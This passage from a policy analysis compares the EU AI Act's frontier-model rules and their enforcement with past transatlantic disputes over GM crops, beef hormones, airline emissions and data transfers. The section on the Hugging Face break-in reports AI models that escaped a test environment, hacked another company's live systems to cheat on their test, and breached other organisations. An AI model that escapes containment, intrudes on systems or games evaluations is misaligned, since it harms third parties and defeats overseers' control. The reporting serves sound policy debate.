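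Only some crops met these conditions. Canadian canola growers kept their GM varieties separate from 1995 to 1997 and continued to supply Europe and Japan, because separation cost less than giving up GM canola. Flax growers relied too heavily on European buyers to risk the same approach, so European demand determined which flax all Canadian farmers could plant. European demand had little effect on soybean planting. Farmers in Brazil and the United States planted GM varieties on about 90% of their soybean land and supplied Europe's smaller demand for conventional beans separately. According to the Commission's 2016 figures, at least 10% of the EU's soy imports were non-GM.

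Fontanelli compared trade agreements that the EU and the United States had made since the WTO ruling and found that neither used them systematically to promote its approach to GMOs. He thinks the EU preferred to leave the subject out, and that the United States was slowly prevailing in setting trade standards for biotechnology. But the EU's GMO laws survived in Europe without wide acceptance elsewhere. Its frontier AI rules could too, although they would be cheaper to follow if other governments required similar work.

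### Europe's reliance on foreign models

Europe depends on foreign AI developers much as it depends on foreign soybean farmers. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. These figures don't measure how much Europeans use each region's models, but few of the strongest models are European.

Mistral AI is the main exception to Europe's dependence on imported AI models. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, a large sum for a European start-up, but OpenAI announced a $40 billion round the same year. In 2024 the German developer Aleph Alpha moved away from competing to build the largest models. Even European models often run on foreign infrastructure. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market in 2025, and European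 providers about 15%.

Chinese developers offer a partial alternative. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so a European company can download one and run it on its own computers. The supplier can't take it back, whereas feed importers need new soybeans every year. But a downloaded model soon falls behind newer ones, and the company depends on the developer for the next version. Some customers also distrust Chinese providers. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's chatbot service in January 2025.

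Bans on GM soy and AI safety rules differ in how many suppliers they would exclude. In 2013, about 90% of the EU's soy imports came from four countries that grew mostly GM varieties, so a ban would have cut off nearly every large supplier at once. By contrast, if one AI company refuses to meet the safety duties, Europeans can switch to a competitor that accepts them, and most leading American companies have signed the Code of Practice. Dependence would become a serious weakness if several companies threatened to leave together, or if one had a model far better than the rest.

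### AI products that reached Europe late

Companies have already delayed or withheld AI products from the EU, but mostly because of other laws.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Bard, Google's chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and Britain | Ireland's privacy regulator said Google had not given it enough information |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived at the end of March 2025, five months after the United States | Apple said the Digital Markets Act could force it to weaken privacy and security |
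| Meta AI, a chatbot | Arrived in March 2025 after Meta had paused a 2024 launch | Ireland's privacy regulator objected to training on Europeans' public posts |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | From September 2024 the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU | Meta cited an "unpredictable" regulatory environment |

OpenAI also launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU until the end of February 2025. Britain and Switzerland had to wait too, and the AI Act does not apply there, so the Act cannot fully explain the delay.

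All these decisions came before the safety duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so they are evidence of how companies respond to privacy and competition law. Most delays lasted months, and most products eventually arrived. Meta's Llama licence was the most serious restriction because it kept European developers from building on the models directly, but Europeans could still use products that companies elsewhere had built with them.

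In May 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the law. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI later signed the Code.

It is unclear whether withholding a product changes EU rules. Apple delayed Apple Intelligence on European iPhones, but the Commission did not drop its demands. In March 2025, less than two weeks before the European release, the Commission set out in detail how Apple had to open its devices to competitors' products. Privacy law offers some evidence that withholding products can change rules, since the Commission proposed in November 2025 to make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data. But many European companies also wanted that change, and privacy regulators had already accepted in principle that such training could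 be lawful.

### Complying or leaving

There is no public figure for what Article 55 costs a provider, but a hypothetical example can illustrate the scale. Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and earns a fifth of it, €4 billion, in the EU. After paying to run its models for European customers, it keeps 30% of that, or €1.2 billion a year. If it employs 200 people solely to meet the safety duties, at €500,000 each, it spends €100 million a year. Leaving the EU would therefore cost it twelve times as much as complying.

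Even the maximum fine, €600 million for a company of this size, would not reverse this result. A company that spent €100 million on compliance and still paid that fine every year would keep €500 million. Assuming 200 staff probably overstates the extra cost, because leading developers already test their models for dangerous abilities and protect them against theft. Some governments outside Europe also require part of this work. In September 2025, for example, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

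The calculation leaves out some risks that matter more to a provider than salaries. If the Commission demanded changes to a model or restricted its sale, a competitor could win customers. Documents a company hands over could also become evidence against it in Europe or elsewhere. A company that expected an order it could not accept might leave the European market even if the paperwork cost little.

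An AI company also loses less by leaving Europe when computing power is scarce. A soybean exporter that loses the European market has to find other buyers, perhaps at a lower price, as Canadian flax exporters did in China. An AI company short of chips can use the ones that served Europe for customers it could not serve before. If it earned the same margin from those customers, it would lose almost nothing in the short run. But it would give up a large market to its competitors, and it might struggle to win Europeans back once chips became plentiful.

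Most providers would probably spend less by offering one compliant model worldwide. The safety duties apply to the model regardless of how many customers it has, so a provider evaluates it and secures its weights once. A second, weaker model for Europe would need its own training, testing and updates, and it would fall under the same duties if its training also used more than 10^25 operations. A smaller model could avoid those duties, but it would be clearly worse than what competitors sell in Europe.

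Withholding features is much easier, because a provider can train one model and switch off its voice mode, memory or ability to act in a browser for users in the EU. Blocking a country online costs far less than keeping GM and non-GM grain separate from field to port. The Brussels effect is therefore likely to be stronger for how models are trained and tested than for the products companies build on them.

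Crum doubts that the AI Act will become a world standard. He argues that AI brings uncertain dangers rather than a few well-defined ones, and that its market may not be as concentrated as that of internet platforms. The Act is also largely procedural, so he expects countries to learn from one another's rules and keep their differences. But he notes that AI companies can benefit from regulation, because customers may trust a product more when a government oversees it. The procedural approach makes the frontier AI rules cheap to follow worldwide, but a company whose own safety policy already meets the Code may change little about its models.

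### If Europe gets a weaker model, or none

If a provider withheld only some features, the safety duties would still apply to the underlying model. European users would notice the missing features, and the company could blame EU law without saying which rule was responsible. The frontier AI rules could then lose support because of a dispute over privacy or competition.

The duties cover models on the EU market, so they would not apply if the provider withheld the model altogether. The AI Office would lose its source of documents and incident reports, but Europeans would still face some of the danger. Keeping a GM seed out of the EU also kept the plant out of European fields, but keeping a model out would not prevent someone elsewhere from using it to prepare a cyberattack on Europe. The EU therefore has a safety reason to keep providers in its market, and companies could use that reason in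 negotiations.

European businesses would also apply pressure. A software company in Munich would have to compete with American firms using a better model, just as a pig farmer without soymeal would have to compete with foreign pork. Software developers, banks and manufacturers across the EU could complain together, as the feed industry did. Judging by the feed industry's record, they would probably ask for quicker decisions and narrow exceptions before asking for repeal. But AI companies need no approval to sell, so their customers would more likely ask the Commission to interpret the duties leniently or not to enforce them against a particular provider.

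Some Europeans would conclude the opposite and ask for more investment in European models. The Takshashila Institution argues in *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* that reliance on foreign technology has become a vulnerability for the EU and may be shifting its policy from regulation towards competition. It cites the Apply AI strategy of October 2025, which promotes AI use in ten industries and aims to make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers.

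The EU's experience with feed suggests that independence would take a long time. In 2018 the Commission published a report on growing more protein crops. Its 2026 plan aims for EU farms to supply 35% of the protein that animal feed gets from oilseeds and protein crops by 2035, up from 25.8%. Even if the plan succeeds, almost two thirds of that protein will still come from abroad.

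## Enforcement by the Commission

The Commission had to make national governments accept the GM products the EU had approved, as well as handle approvals, but it mostly gave up on making them comply. Several governments kept their bans after a WTO panel ruled against them in 2006, and the Commission rarely took any government to court. This reluctance left restrictions on GM products in place, but under the AI Act the Commission has to enforce rules against companies, so the same reluctance would weaken the restrictions.

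### How the national bans survived

EU law let a government temporarily ban an approved GM crop on its territory if new evidence pointed to a risk. The Commission then had to propose a decision on the ban for member states to vote on. In June 2005 the Commission asked environment ministers to end eight bans in Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg, but they rejected all eight proposals by qualified majority.

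EU ministers continued to reject Commission proposals to lift national GM bans after the WTO ruling. On 18 December 2006, less than a month after WTO members adopted the panel's report, they voted down a proposal to end Austria's bans on two GM maize varieties, MON810 and T25. In February 2007 they rejected a proposal to end Hungary's ban on MON810. The Commission tried again to end both countries' bans in March 2009, and 22 of the 27 governments voted against it.

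Governments almost never reached such clear majorities on approvals, as the later votes on maize 1507 showed. A minister who had no objection to GM maize could still want each country to keep the right to refuse it. Ministers also argued that EU risk assessments took too little account of regional differences in farming and wildlife.

The Commission did prevail on imports. In October 2007 ministers failed to agree on whether Austria had to admit the two varieties as food and feed. The decision then fell to the Commission, which in May 2008 ordered Austria to admit them. Austria continued to ban their cultivation.

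### Why the Commission rarely sued

The Commission can also take a government to the EU's Court of Justice. At the time, getting a fine this way was slow. The Commission had to send two warnings and win a judgment, and if the government ignored that judgment, the Commission had to go back to court and ask for a penalty.

France went through the whole enforcement process over Directive 2001/18, the law on releasing GMOs, which it had to write into national law by October 2002. The court ruled against France in July 2004 and fined it €10 million in December 2008. France had passed the missing law by then. It had also banned MON810 earlier that year, but the fine was only for the late law.

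Poland lost a case in 2009 over a law that banned the sale of all GM seed, which it had defended partly on religious and ethical grounds. In 2013 it banned the growing of two specific GM crops instead.

The Commission had good reasons not to sue more often. Ministers had repeatedly defended one another's bans. A case could last six years, during which the Commission needed the same governments' votes for its other proposals. Few farmers outside Spain were asking for GM seeds. In July 2010 the Commission instead proposed letting member states opt out of GM cultivation.

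The Commission's lenient enforcement in the GMO dispute happened to lead to a stricter outcome, because it kept GM crops out of the fields. If the Commission is as lenient in enforcing Article 55 of the AI Act, nobody will restrain the AI companies.

The national GMO bans are an imperfect guide to how the Commission will treat AI companies, because ministers do not vote on AI fines. But the Commission avoided suing governments over the bans because doing so would have been politically damaging and brought little benefit, and American retaliation could make a first AI fine look just as unattractive.

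### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had a series of increasingly severe powers.

| Power | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | A stated legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluations (Article 92) | Test a model itself or appoint outside experts | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate |
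| Measures (Article 93) | Ask a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For risk reduction, an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Interim measures | Act urgently, for example to stop a release | Prima facie evidence of an infringement |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine a large provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Preliminary findings, with at least 21 days for a reply |

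The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedural details. When the Commission demands access to a model, it can ask for the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that runs the model, and it can ask for more access than the provider's own staff have. It can also tell the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could see the test questions and train its next version to pass them.

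The Commission may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation, but it must check their independence. It looks at their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Many firms that specialise in testing advanced models earn money from the companies that build them, so the pool of suitable experts could be small.

Interim measures are the closest thing in the frontier AI rules to the permission a GM crop needs. In urgent cases the Commission can order them before it opens a formal proceeding, in particular to keep a model off the market. But it has to act quickly and may not yet have the evidence it needs.

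In less urgent cases, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A shortage of people who can test models would therefore delay both the evaluation and the steps that follow it.

Stan points out that the Commission can fine a provider for refusing access or giving misleading information. Such a fine may be the easiest first one to defend in court, because the Commission would not have to prove how dangerous a model is.

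### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's live systems to cheat on the test they were taking. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test environment and attacking another company's production systems.

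Companies other than OpenAI were involved in such incidents. Anthropic said on 31 July that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Borak (2026) also lists Meta as a company whose models were involved in hacking incidents.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the post. If OpenAI did notify the EU, it either thought the Act covered the incident or preferred not to dispute whether it did.

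*当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, made no public attempt to hold OpenAI responsible and worked with it to repair the damage. The commentary also reports that safety experts found OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during tests in May and let the training continue. If that is right, the decision that mattered came two months before the attack, while OpenAI was still developing the model.

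### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The AI Act may not apply to that stage. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, meaning first made available in the EU. Huxiu concludes that a provider can argue that the duties on documentation, testing and incident reports begin only then. The New York Times also described the attack as a murky area for enforcement, according to a summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

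The exemption makes sense for most research, since a university that trains an experimental model and never releases it should not need a compliance department. But lawmakers assumed that the danger would reach the public when a company offered the model to customers, and the models that attacked Hugging Face did so without any customer involved.

EU Directive 2001/18 requires consent for field trials of GM crops as well as for their sale, because pollen from a trial can spread to neighbouring fields. A separate directive covers laboratory work with GM microorganisms, which lawmakers anticipated could also escape.

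There are arguments for applying the AI Act to the July attack anyway:

- Article 55 tells providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale and use.
- The Act's general exemption for research does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that breaks into another company's systems has left the laboratory.
- Stan identifies one of the two models as Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exemption would not cover it.

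None of these settles the matter, because OpenAI could answer that Article 55 applies only to models on the market. Huxiu treats the models as unreleased. OpenAI could also argue that by "real-world conditions" the Act means planned trials of a finished system. Timing is another obstacle to a fine, because the duties already applied in July 2026 but the Commission's power to fine did not. OpenAI would therefore object to any penalty for conduct that had ended by August.

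The Commission has signalled that it reads the rules broadly. Its notice announcing the start of enforcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists "AI acting outside human control" among the risks that the rules for the most advanced models address, and notes that this risk had recently drawn public attention. The notice does not mention OpenAI or say whether the rules cover unreleased models. That legal question was still open in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

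If the duties begin only at release, a developer could run its most capable model internally for months with no obligation to assess it, secure it or report an accident. Some American states have started to apply their rules earlier. Huxiu reports that California counts the computing used for retraining towards its threshold and that a law in Illinois names development as a trigger, although the main disclosure duties still depend on deployment.

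### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The requests became public on 26 August, when the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, spoke to Euractiv and a Commission spokesman confirmed them. Some reports give 29 August, the day Huxiu says Virkkunen confirmed the requests.

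The spokesman said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, but not all of these requests covered safety. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the companies were asked about copyright, and that only some developers of the most advanced models were asked about safety and security. Mätzler similarly writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

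Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know from those developers:

- how they protect a model and its infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal it;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The copyright questions went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions. In March, an AI Office official had said that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including this summary (Bertuzzi, 2026). Most of the first wave therefore sought overdue documents and answers. This is a sensible start for a new regulator, but it does very little to test the safety duties.

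Virkkunen said the Commission wrote to only some providers because it had been in close contact with others for months. Such contact can produce information faster than a formal letter, but it leaves no public record. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company that received no letter had already answered well or had a friendlier relationship with officials.

Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, a company that does not reply can expect a second request, and then a fine for failing to answer.

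In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news service Rapporteur, a Commission spokesperson said the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the two companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

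These questions concern the substance of Article 55 and test the Commission's authority with little effort. If either company refused to answer on the grounds that the Act exempts testing before release, the Commission would have to decide whether to impose a fine, and the Court of Justice could then settle whether the exemption applies. If both answer, the Commission learns what happened, but that legal question remains unresolved.

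### Forty people

The AI Office has few people to read the answers. In July, Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, puts the number working on AI safety at 40, and The New York Times reported about 40 in September. These figures probably describe roughly the same group at different times.

Fortune reported at the end of July that the AI Office was getting 38 more staff. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts held its first meeting this summer. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, the Commission also wants to use specialised AI safety firms, but public authorities have to compete with the private sector for experts.

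Suppose ten companies provide systemic-risk models and each releases three important ones a year. Forty people would then have to cover 30 models a year, or about one and a third people per model, while also reading incident reports, answering complaints and preparing for court. The office could examine a few models thoroughly or many superficially.

Staff shortages did not weaken the GMO laws, because seed companies could not sell a crop in the EU until its review was finished. AI providers can sell their models while the AI Office works through its backlog, so staff shortages there can weaken enforcement.

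### Too slow, or looking in the wrong place?

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and a party ally of Ursula von der Leyen, has criticised the Commission's response more than once. Uuk, citing Politico, reports that in early October Voss said enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. But in August he had urged the AI Office not to waste its limited capacity on "niche concerns" and to follow the priorities of the Commission's platform regulators. Following those priorities could leave even fewer people to enforce the frontier AI rules.

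Three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) wrote an open letter asking the European Council, the body of EU national leaders, for stronger enforcement of those rules. Two members of the Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with every further step the law allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also note that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about computing power and test results.

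Their second request is probably more important, because a provider estimates its own computing total, runs its own evaluations and writes its own account of an incident. If a regulator cannot check these statements, it can enforce only the duty to make them.

Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Bertuzzi that the Commission must not spend its enforcement resources solely on cyberattacks and loss of control, and that headlines should not set its priorities. In November she became one of two chairs of the AI Act's advisory forum, which formally advises the Commission. The Commission has about 40 safety staff, so moving any of them to work on discrimination and other fundamental rights would leave fewer for the four risks that the Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess.

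The Commission has replied that enforcement is under way and will go further if necessary. On 1 September, Virkkunen wrote that it was ready to take every step needed to make companies meet their obligations, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). A few weeks later, she repeated that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, although Washington opposes international regulation. When the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the Parliament, warned that the US administration might treat their use as an attack on American commercial interests.

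Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission is failing to act. It opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. By that standard, an AI fine before 2028 would be quick. But X was still running the same service when it was fined, whereas an AI provider may replace its model several times in two years. If the AI Office worked at the same pace, it would mostly fine providers over models that nobody uses any more. Its use of interim measures and access orders, which can take effect while a model is still on sale, is therefore a better sign of how seriously it enforces the rules than the date of its first fine.

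The Commission may also be undecided. The New York Times reported in September, based on more than 20 interviews, that von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow.

### How non-enforcement would look from outside

The public could see that the Commission was not enforcing the GMO rules against Austria or Hungary, because the governments published their bans, ministers voted on them, and seed companies and the United States complained. Under the AI Act, the Commission's requests to providers and their answers are mostly confidential, and companies that benefit from leniency have no reason to mention it. If the AI Office takes little public action, providers may be complying, the Office may be settling problems in private, or it may have stopped trying to enforce the rules.

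Some signs would help to tell these apart.

| What outsiders would see | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Providers still publish no training-data summary, and the Commission does nothing | It tolerates even a breach that anyone can check |
| It keeps sending requests but announces no evaluation by late 2027 | It lacks the staff or the will to test providers' claims |
| A company has a second serious incident and receives no order | Its answers about the first one had no consequences |
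| The Commission closes a case on the basis of commitments it does not publish | Nobody outside can check whether the company keeps them |
| New cases stop during trade talks with Washington | Enforcement has become something to bargain with |

The training-data summary falls under the copyright and transparency rules, but it is the most useful early indicator of how strictly the Commission will enforce the Act because it is public. If the Commission tolerates a missing summary, it is unlikely to be strict about a confidential safety assessment. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's first months will shape whether providers take the Code of Practice seriously or treat it as symbolic. Companies will learn before the public does whether responding late to the Commission has consequences.

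An absence of fines would be weak evidence that the Commission is not enforcing the rules. The Commission has five years to penalise an infringement, so it could still act in 2031 on something a provider did in 2026. It can also reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

Outsiders have few ways to push the Commission to act. Its general complaint tool covers AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as chatbots, but not the models underneath them. People who work with a provider can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool. The panel of 60 experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. Companies that build on someone else's model have the strongest position. They can complain about its provider, and if the Commission opens a case on their complaint,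 it must hear them before closing it. But they are also the provider's customers, and a firm that depends on a model has little interest in asking the Commission to restrict it.

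## Other transatlantic disputes as a check on the comparison

So far, the evidence on how durable EU rules are has come from one dispute. GM food may have been a special case, because people eat it and it arrived soon after mad cow disease. The United States has also fought European rules on beef, bananas, airline emissions, personal data and companies' supply chains. Some of these rules outlasted years of sanctions, while the EU backed down on others even though Washington had imposed none.

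### Beef and bananas

American ranchers use growth hormones on about two thirds of their cattle. The EU began restricting these hormones in 1981, after reports of illegal hormone use in French veal and fears that it had affected Italian teenagers. Since 1 January 1989 the EU has refused all meat from treated cattle. The United States responded that day with 100% tariffs on European goods worth about $93 million a year and kept them until 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*.

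Washington then took the ban to the WTO and won. In February 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that the EU had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment, and the EU missed the May 1999 deadline for producing one. The United States asked to impose sanctions on $202 million of trade a year, and arbitrators allowed $116.8 million. ASIL's *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again* reports that Canada could sanction a further C$11.3 million. In July 1999 Washington put 100% duties on Roquefort, truffles, Dijon mustard and other European products. It spared British goods because the British government favoured lifting the ban.

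The EU's WTO defeat over hormone-treated beef was worse than its later loss over GM crops, where the panel objected mainly to delay. The EU kept the beef ban anyway and commissioned 17 studies. In 2003 it banned one hormone permanently as a carcinogen and the other five provisionally. In October 2008 the WTO's Appellate Body let the EU keep its ban and the United States keep its tariffs. Three months later the United States announced a new list of EU products to target, including a 300% duty on Roquefort, but it postponed the change and the two sides settled in May 2009.

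Under the settlement the EU opened a duty-free beef quota of 20,000 tonnes a year, rising to 45,000 in the fourth year (USTR, 2009). Only beef from untreated cattle qualified, so the ban did not change. American ranchers were disappointed because Australia, Uruguay and Argentina filled much of the quota. In December 2016 the Obama administration took the first steps towards restoring the tariffs (USTR, *Obama Administration Takes Action to Address European Union’s Unfair Trade Practices*, 2016). A later agreement instead reserved 35,000 tonnes of the quota for the United States, phased in over seven years (EUbusiness). The ban was still in force in August 2025, when the Commission called its food safety rules a "clear red line" (Food Safety News, *EU protects food standards in agreement with U.S*, 2025).

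The ban had strong support inside Europe. Cattle farmers feared cheaper American beef, the EU already had more beef than it could sell, and consumer groups wanted the ban kept. The tariffs hurt makers of cheese and mustard, who had no say over cattle farming.

Sanctions worked better in the banana dispute than in the beef dispute. Issues in Science and Technology's *More than a Food Fight* recalls that commentators around 2000 expected a transatlantic collision over beef, bananas and GM foods. In April 1999 the WTO let the United States impose sanctions on $191 million of EU trade a year over import rules that favoured bananas from former European colonies. Two years later the EU agreed to change the rules. The sanctions were larger than in the beef case but still tiny compared with total transatlantic trade. The greater difference was probably political, since shoppers did not think Latin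 American bananas were dangerous and Germany had opposed the rules from the start.

### Airline emissions

From 1 January 2012 the EU required airlines to hold emission permits for every flight that used its airports. The requirement covered the whole flight, so an American airline flying from Los Angeles to Frankfurt needed permits even for the carbon dioxide it emitted over the United States. American airlines had sued and lost at the EU's Court of Justice in December 2011.

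Foreign governments then applied pressure in other ways. Airbus said China was holding up aircraft orders worth billions of dollars, and in March 2012 the heads of Airbus and several European airlines asked their governments to prevent a trade conflict. The US Congress passed a law allowing the transport secretary to bar American airlines from complying. On 12 November 2012 the Commission proposed suspending the requirement for flights to and from countries outside Europe. EU lawmakers approved the suspension the following April, just before airlines had to hand in their first permits. They have since extended it several times, but flights within Europe have stayed in the scheme.

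The official reason was to give the UN's aviation body time to agree a global scheme, which it did in 2016. But the EU had waited years for such a scheme before it acted alone, so the timing was probably due to foreign pressure.

The dispute over Europe's airline emissions rule is a bad sign for the frontier AI rules, because the two have much in common. The airline rule did not keep anyone out of the market, and it was cheap, since airlines received most of their permits free. Americans objected that it covered what their companies did outside Europe. The AI Act's safety duties also cover work that companies mostly do elsewhere, such as training and testing a model in California. The threat to Airbus turned a European company with little interest in the rule into a lobbyist against it, as a tariff on German cars could do to carmakers. However, airlines were more united than AI companies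 are, since no large American airline supported the emissions rule, whereas most leading AI developers have signed the Code of Practice.

### Personal data

EU privacy law lets companies send personal data abroad only if the data remain adequately protected. In 2000 the Commission accepted American protections in an agreement called Safe Harbour. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's data transfers to the United States after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015 and its replacement, the Privacy Shield, in July 2020.

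The Commission started work on a replacement each time, because thousands of European companies relied on American services. The United States also made concessions in October 2022, when President Biden limited surveillance by executive order and created a body to review Europeans' complaints. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop its transfers, but the Commission approved a third agreement in July, before the order took effect. The EU's General Court upheld that agreement in September 2025.

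The text of the law therefore stayed in place, and data kept flowing, mostly under standard contracts between companies. American officials still object to such laws. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, counts 34 jurisdictions whose rules on cross-border data appear in this year's US report on trade barriers, up from 27 in 2025. In Science|Business' *EU/US divergence in data protection holds lessons for global regulation* (2023), Dragoş Tudorache, who helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, warned legislators not to repeat the split over privacy.

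The courts mattered because they took no part in tariff negotiations, and because anyone whose data a company holds can complain to a regulator and then go to court. Nobody has a comparable right to demand enforcement of Article 55, so the frontier AI rules lack the protection that kept the privacy law from becoming a formality.

### Deforestation and supply chains

The newest cases show how fast the EU can loosen rules that many of its own companies dislike. A 2023 law requires firms that sell soya, cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber or wood to show that the goods do not come from recently cleared forest. It was due to apply from December 2024, but Brazil, Indonesia and European foresters objected, and in May 2024 the Biden administration asked for a delay. More than three years after the law was adopted, no company has had to comply with it. Lawmakers have postponed it twice, most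 recently to 30 December 2026 for larger companies and June 2027 for the smallest.

The due-diligence directive of 2024 requires large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. The Commission proposed cutting it back in February 2025, less than a year after its adoption, and lawmakers did so a year later. The original law covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The new thresholds are 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, which exempts most of the companies originally covered. Lawmakers also dropped the duty to adopt a climate plan and postponed the start to July 2029.

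Washington wanted both changes. The joint trade statement of August 2025, which did not mention the AI Act, included EU promises to address American concerns about the deforestation law and to keep the due-diligence rules from unduly restricting trade. That October the American and Qatari energy ministers warned that the due-diligence law endangered Europe's gas supply. BDO's *International Trade Policy Developments Report Q1 2026* (2026) lists new American concerns about the deforestation law, and Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026) reports that Washington still wanted Brussels to address the deal's regulatory matters.

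But the Commission had proposed the due-diligence cuts five months before the deal, and in May 2025 the leaders of Germany and France had called for scrapping the directive. American pressure probably reinforced a decision that European companies had already won. The cuts are also the clearest precedent for weakening the frontier AI rules by raising a threshold, although raising the AI threshold would not require a new law, as the cuts did.

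### What the surviving rules have in common

| Rule | If the EU does nothing | Europe depended on | Public attention | European industry | American pressure | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops and food | Product stays out | Imported feed, but not seed | High, later low | Shops against GM food, feed traders for imports | WTO ruling, no sanctions | Scope, for gene-edited plants |
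| Beef hormones | Treated beef stays out | Little, as it had surplus beef | High | For the ban | WTO ruling, then sanctions | None of the four layers |
| Bananas | Old import rules continue | Latin American fruit | Low | Divided | WTO ruling, then sanctions | Text |
| Airline emissions | Permits required | Foreign buyers of Airbus aircraft | Low | Against | A law against compliance | Scope |
| Data transfers | Data keep flowing | American online services | Moderate | Against strict limits | Diplomatic complaints | Practice |
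| Deforestation | Duties start on a set date | Imported soya, cocoa and coffee | Low | Mostly against | Requests for delay, trade deal | Text (start date) |
| Due diligence | Duties start on a set date | American gas | Low | Mostly against | Trade deal, warnings about gas | Text and scope |

The position of European industry best fits the outcomes of these disputes. Farmers supported the beef ban, which held, and supermarkets helped keep GM food off the shelves. The EU approved GM feed, which livestock farmers wanted, even though feed also needs approval before it can be sold. Industry opposed the airline, deforestation and due-diligence rules. Data transfers are the exception, because courts kept the law's text intact against the wishes of most companies.

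Of the possible explanations, American sanctions fit the outcomes of these disputes worst. The beef ban survived the longest sanctions, and the EU cut back its due-diligence law without facing any. Sanctions hurt exporters, but European companies that have to obey a rule have a more constant reason to oppose it.

How long a rule lasts may also depend on whom it protects. The rules on beef and GM food protected what Europeans themselves eat, while those on aviation, deforestation and supply chains mostly protected the climate or people far away. When American officials complained about European barriers to their food in spring 2025, Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič answered that health and safety issues were "not up for negotiations", according to Euronews (2025). The frontier AI rules fall in between. They could protect Europeans from a cyberattack on a hospital, but people don't see that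 protection when they shop, and few voters know the rules exist.

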